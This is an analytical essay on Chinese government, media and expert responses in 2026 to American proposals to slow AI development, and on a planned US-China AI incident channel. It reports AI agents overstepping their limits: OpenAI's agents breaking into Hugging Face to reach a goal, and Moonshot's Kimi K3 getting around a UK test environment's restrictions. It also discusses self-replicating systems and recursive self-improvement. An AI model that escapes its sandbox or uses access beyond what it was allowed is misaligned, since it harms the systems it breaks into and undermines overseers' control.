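The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and for years Party leaders who wanted AI to be "controllable" seemed to mean that China should control it, rather than that engineers should be able to control it. Sheehan thinks this had begun to change by 2024. The Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy roughly every five years, put AI safety in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. The plenum was therefore probably concerned about large-scale accidents, though an official explainer mentioned only jobs, privacy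 and international relations.

The frameworks of 2024 and 2025 are more specific. They describe a machine that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, copies itself and competes with people for control, which is very close to what worries American safety researchers. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said that the 2025 version aimed to prevent threats to human survival.

In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told a business conference in Dalian that the risks of "losing control of technology" were increasingly prominent and that slow regulation could have serious consequences, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries should be more alert to risk and keep AI safe and controllable.

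Party publications differ in how they describe the danger. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) insisted in the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao* that AI was a tool for production with no consciousness or values of its own. Yang warned that mystifying AI, for instance by panicking about machines replacing people, could lead to strategic misjudgements.

On 24 July the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published *Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Zhong Yan compared the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers, and argued that an AI can do harm without malice because a capable system with one goal and enough tools can reach that goal in a way nobody foresaw.

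The two articles are compatible, since a tool can be dangerous without having a mind. Zhong concludes that AI governance should speed up while development continues, and that refusing to develop or use AI is never the right answer. The commentary blames the accident on the American preference for leaving AI to the market. Chinese officials had therefore settled much of their answer to Amodei seven weeks before he published his essay.

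### The first replies

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. The next day Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a government outlet. It was probably not a reply, since a minister's article would normally take more than a day to prepare. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, so his views matter, but a minister's essay does not create rules.

Chen was most concerned that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability. His next concern was cyberattacks that would make it easier to collect sensitive data. Catherine Thorbecke points out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that he did not mention human extinction. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. A minister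 responsible for catching spies is likely to put such threats first, so his list is weak evidence of what worries the rest of the leadership.

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied at a routine briefing on 14 September. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interests, and called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development of AI. His remarks stated the government's official position, but he did not say whether China would slow down, or on what conditions it might.

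State newspapers were blunter. China Daily called the three American executives' proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Party, accused Anthropic of following a Cold War playbook. These editorials show which views the Party is happy for the public to hear, but they do not commit the government to anything.

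Global Times then extended the accusation to both sides of the American debate. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who argue that the executives who want to slow down and the politicians who refuse both aim to contain China. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down.

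This is partly true, since Amodei did ask for measures to preserve the American lead. But his fears about safety may still be sincere, because someone who believed AI was dangerous could also want the United States to stay ahead. Ma predicted that no company would slow down. By December, according to The Free Press Journal, both Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had done real harm to OpenAI's competitive position. Outsiders have only the companies' own statements as evidence of how much they slowed.

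Qi also cites Stanford University's estimate that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7 per cent. A reader who believes that China has nearly caught up would see an American call for everyone to slow down as an attempt to freeze the race just before the United States loses its lead. Chinese weapons experts made a similar objection to a simultaneous end to nuclear tests in 1993.

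Some of the Chinese experts were more interested in cooperation. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, who worried that Washington's preoccupation with containing China would push safety aside and make common rules harder to write. He objected to using AI governance to lock in a technological advantage, so he might accept limits that bind both countries equally.

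### The Washington summit

Xi visited Washington less than two weeks later. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published on 14 September, said in its headline that the two leaders should not be ruled out either. They did not agree to slow down. On 26 September their governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to continue talks, which Washington named the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

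The two heads of state had committed themselves politically by announcing the channel, but their governments still had to decide what it was for. VOA asked American specialists what it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one government should notify the other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify under Triolo's suggestion, but might not be serious enough for the channel Chan expected.

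Triolo also pointed out that neither government can report an incident it has not heard about, so both would first have to require their companies to report serious ones. This would be a real change in both countries, although it would not limit what anyone could build. Each government also has a reason to withhold information, since a report could reveal weaknesses in its networks or what its intelligence agencies can see.

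Trump described the conversation very differently. According to Antena 3's Romanian report *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*, he said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. He added that the two men had not spent long on the subject, and that a leader does not open up access to its technology. If Xi did propose some limit on both countries, it would be the best evidence so far that Beijing would accept limits on its own AI if Washington did the same. But this is only Trump's account, and he may have been describing what he thought Xi wanted rather than anything Xi proposed.

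### The October guidelines

On 9 October the Party and the State Council issued the Opinions on new quality productive forces. These are joint instructions to every ministry and province, so they have much more authority than anything a spokesman or newspaper had said. The leadership asked for wider use of AI under AI Plus and faster breakthroughs in strategic technologies. It also asked for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable".

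VOA notes that government agencies still have to decide who will run the monitoring, what standards companies must meet and what happens to those that break them. Until they do, the call for emergency response does not restrict anyone. The Opinions also do not treat speed itself as a danger. Officials are to press on with AI development while preparing for accidents, as Zhong had recommended in July.

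The Opinions mainly concern economic growth, and officials must have started drafting them well before September. They are therefore better evidence of the leadership's settled policy than of its reaction to Amodei. Still, a month of American warnings, including some about OpenAI's agents, did not lead the Party to drop or delay the call for faster breakthroughs, which may be significant.

China has less experience than the United States with the work the Opinions call for. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that China lags in evaluating catastrophic risks from AI because its work on AI safety is much newer. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and September 2026 and found that developers published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of them. Some companies may have tested their models without publishing the results.

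### From Shenzhen to Hong Kong

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted rentals of advanced chips. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times (2026). Xi is China's highest-ranking official, and other officials will repeat his phrase about human control. However, the phrase has been part of China's diplomatic position since 2023, and Xi did not say which systems might escape control or what either country should stop doing.

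American specialists had expected the next round of talks on AI at or around the Shenzhen summit. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting there, and The Free Press Journal describes the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. The new chip rule may have worsened relations, or the two governments may not have been ready.

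On 30 November Amodei and Altman published further essays on the speed of AI. In his essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Chinese experts responded within days at a forum in Hong Kong organised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore.

Gao Wen gave the firmest reply. He directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises the government on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he said, and regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry. He also said regulators should restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

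Gong Ke, who runs an institute on China's AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation, and wanted a law requiring companies to report incidents. He also urged the US and Chinese governments to make the incident channel work by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

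The moderator was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who has advised the science ministry on AI ethics. In 2023 he co-signed a paper by leading Chinese and Western researchers that warned unchecked AI could lead to human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Hong Kong he said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He also cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

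None of these men can commit the Chinese government. But as Sheehan explains, senior scientists tend to have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where company executives dominate the debate. Gao is especially well connected, and was for years the only scientist to have led the Politburo through a study session on AI.

### How Gao Wen can hold both views

In 2021 Gao had co-written a paper on the risks of AGI. It described a process, often called an intelligence explosion, in which a system repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. The paper argued that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Five years later, Gao still opposed slowing down.

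The two positions are consistent because Gao and his co-authors predicted a catastrophe only if people failed to take countermeasures, and much of their paper was about what those measures should be. Someone who holds this view can want engineers to develop the countermeasures while the rest of the field continues at full speed. The restrictions Gao proposed in Hong Kong apply to the kind of system he feared in 2021. He objects to letting the possible danger of that kind of AI slow down other kinds, such as AI that diagnoses diseases or runs factories.

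Gao's view of when AGI will arrive may matter as much. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, he called AGI a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, argued that research should urgently shift towards safety. A scientist who thinks an intelligence explosion is decades away has no reason to slow down work on today's models. Gao may have changed his mind since then, because the panel in Hong Kong reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

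His job also gives him a reason to favour development, because he runs a large laboratory and advises a government that wants AI throughout the economy. He would find it awkward to endorse an American call to slow down. But given the 2021 paper, he probably does not dismiss the danger in private, and he did not dismiss it in Hong Kong.

Gao and Amodei are closer than the headlines suggested, since both want limits on AI that changes itself, but they differ on what to limit. If a laboratory used its best model to design and train the next one, Amodei's rule would restrict how fast this cycle could run. Gao's rule might not apply if each new model stayed within its design and kept the goals that people gave it, even if the models became far more capable every few months.

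Gao's approach also requires someone to recognise a dangerous system in time. If Xue is right that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit, a rule against systems that rewrite their goals could take effect only after one had done so. A slower pace would give people more time to notice, but it would also delay many systems that pose no such danger, and Gao does not want China to accept that delay. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how good the tests are, and according to Singer, China is behind in testing.

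### Refusal, bargaining or a different fear

The simplest reading of these replies is that Beijing refused, and it clearly does not want a general slowdown on the terms Amodei described. Gao, China Daily and Global Times all rejected the American proposal, and the Opinions call for faster progress.

But almost any Chinese government would have rejected those terms. In the payoff table used earlier, a China that fears a shared danger should hold back only if it thinks the United States is more likely than not to do the same. Trump had publicly ruled that out. In October he told a rally that AI could become "too super" and that people had to keep an eye on it, but he did not offer to slow down. A frightened Chinese leadership would have had as much reason to continue as a confident one, so the refusal is weak evidence of which kind China has.

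A second reading is that Beijing was bargaining. China Daily complained about who had been invited, which suggests that Beijing might take a proposal more seriously if it had helped write it. Global Times used the Americans' own fear of losing control to argue for giving China access, warning that excluding China from global AI innovation would increase that risk. Xi has asked for the United Nations to lead on regulation, and China would have more influence there than in an agreement between American companies.

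If Beijing was bargaining, it asked for a lot and offered little. In none of these statements did Beijing say what limit it would accept on China's own laboratories or how anyone could check it. China's disarmament proposals of 1963 also required no concessions from it when it made them. If Beijing had wanted a deal, it would probably also have pressed harder to get the incident channel working. Chinese officials may have made an offer privately, and Trump's remark in September faintly suggests that they did.

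On the third reading, Beijing has a real concern about control but defines it differently. The texts of 2024 and 2025 are the best evidence, because Beijing had little to gain from inventing scenarios in which AI seeks power. The policy on agents also sets practical requirements that have little to do with censorship. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users must keep the final say over its decisions. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, had asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

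Chinese officials expect to manage such risks with standards, security assessments and outside testing. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. In China, political stability ranks near the top, and "control" can mean the Party's control over information as well as human control over machines. Xi and an American president could therefore both sign a promise to keep AI under human control but expect different things from the promise.

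This third reading explains the most because it accounts for the concern Chinese officials expressed before September, their hostility to a slowdown and their willingness to discuss accidents. The bargaining reading helps explain Beijing's tone and its interest in the United Nations. Most of the evidence is still statements, which are a weaker guide than conduct.

### What Beijing did

The Opinions are the most important Chinese measure on AI since September, and they point towards faster development with more monitoring. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, which Tse says would be the first in the world. Officials said in May that they were speeding up work on a general AI law. The standard and the law could eventually restrict frontier development, depending on their rules for training. Anthropic wants independent monitors inside American AI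 companies, but China has not proposed this for its own.

Beijing has shown that it can make companies delay public releases. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules, though the delay did not affect training. Many released major products soon after the rules took effect.

Beijing did not obviously try to exploit the American companies' slowdown either. In November it was still holding back most of the Nvidia chips that Washington had approved for China. This is evidence that Beijing was not racing, but it had industrial reasons for holding the chips back, so the decision does not show concern about safety. Three months is a short time for a government whose earlier AI plans took more than a year. The American chip rule of November will also make it hard to tell whether Chinese laboratories slow down by choice or for lack of chips.

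Chinese leaders may also not have had a serious fright yet. The accidents that alarmed Americans in 2026 happened at American companies, which let Chinese commentators treat them as proof of American carelessness. They would find that harder after a similar accident at a Chinese laboratory. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, so Chinese models can do this too. Singer warns that incidents inside China may go unreported, so Xi might not hear about one. The compulsory reporting that Gong asked for in Hong Kong would make this less likely.
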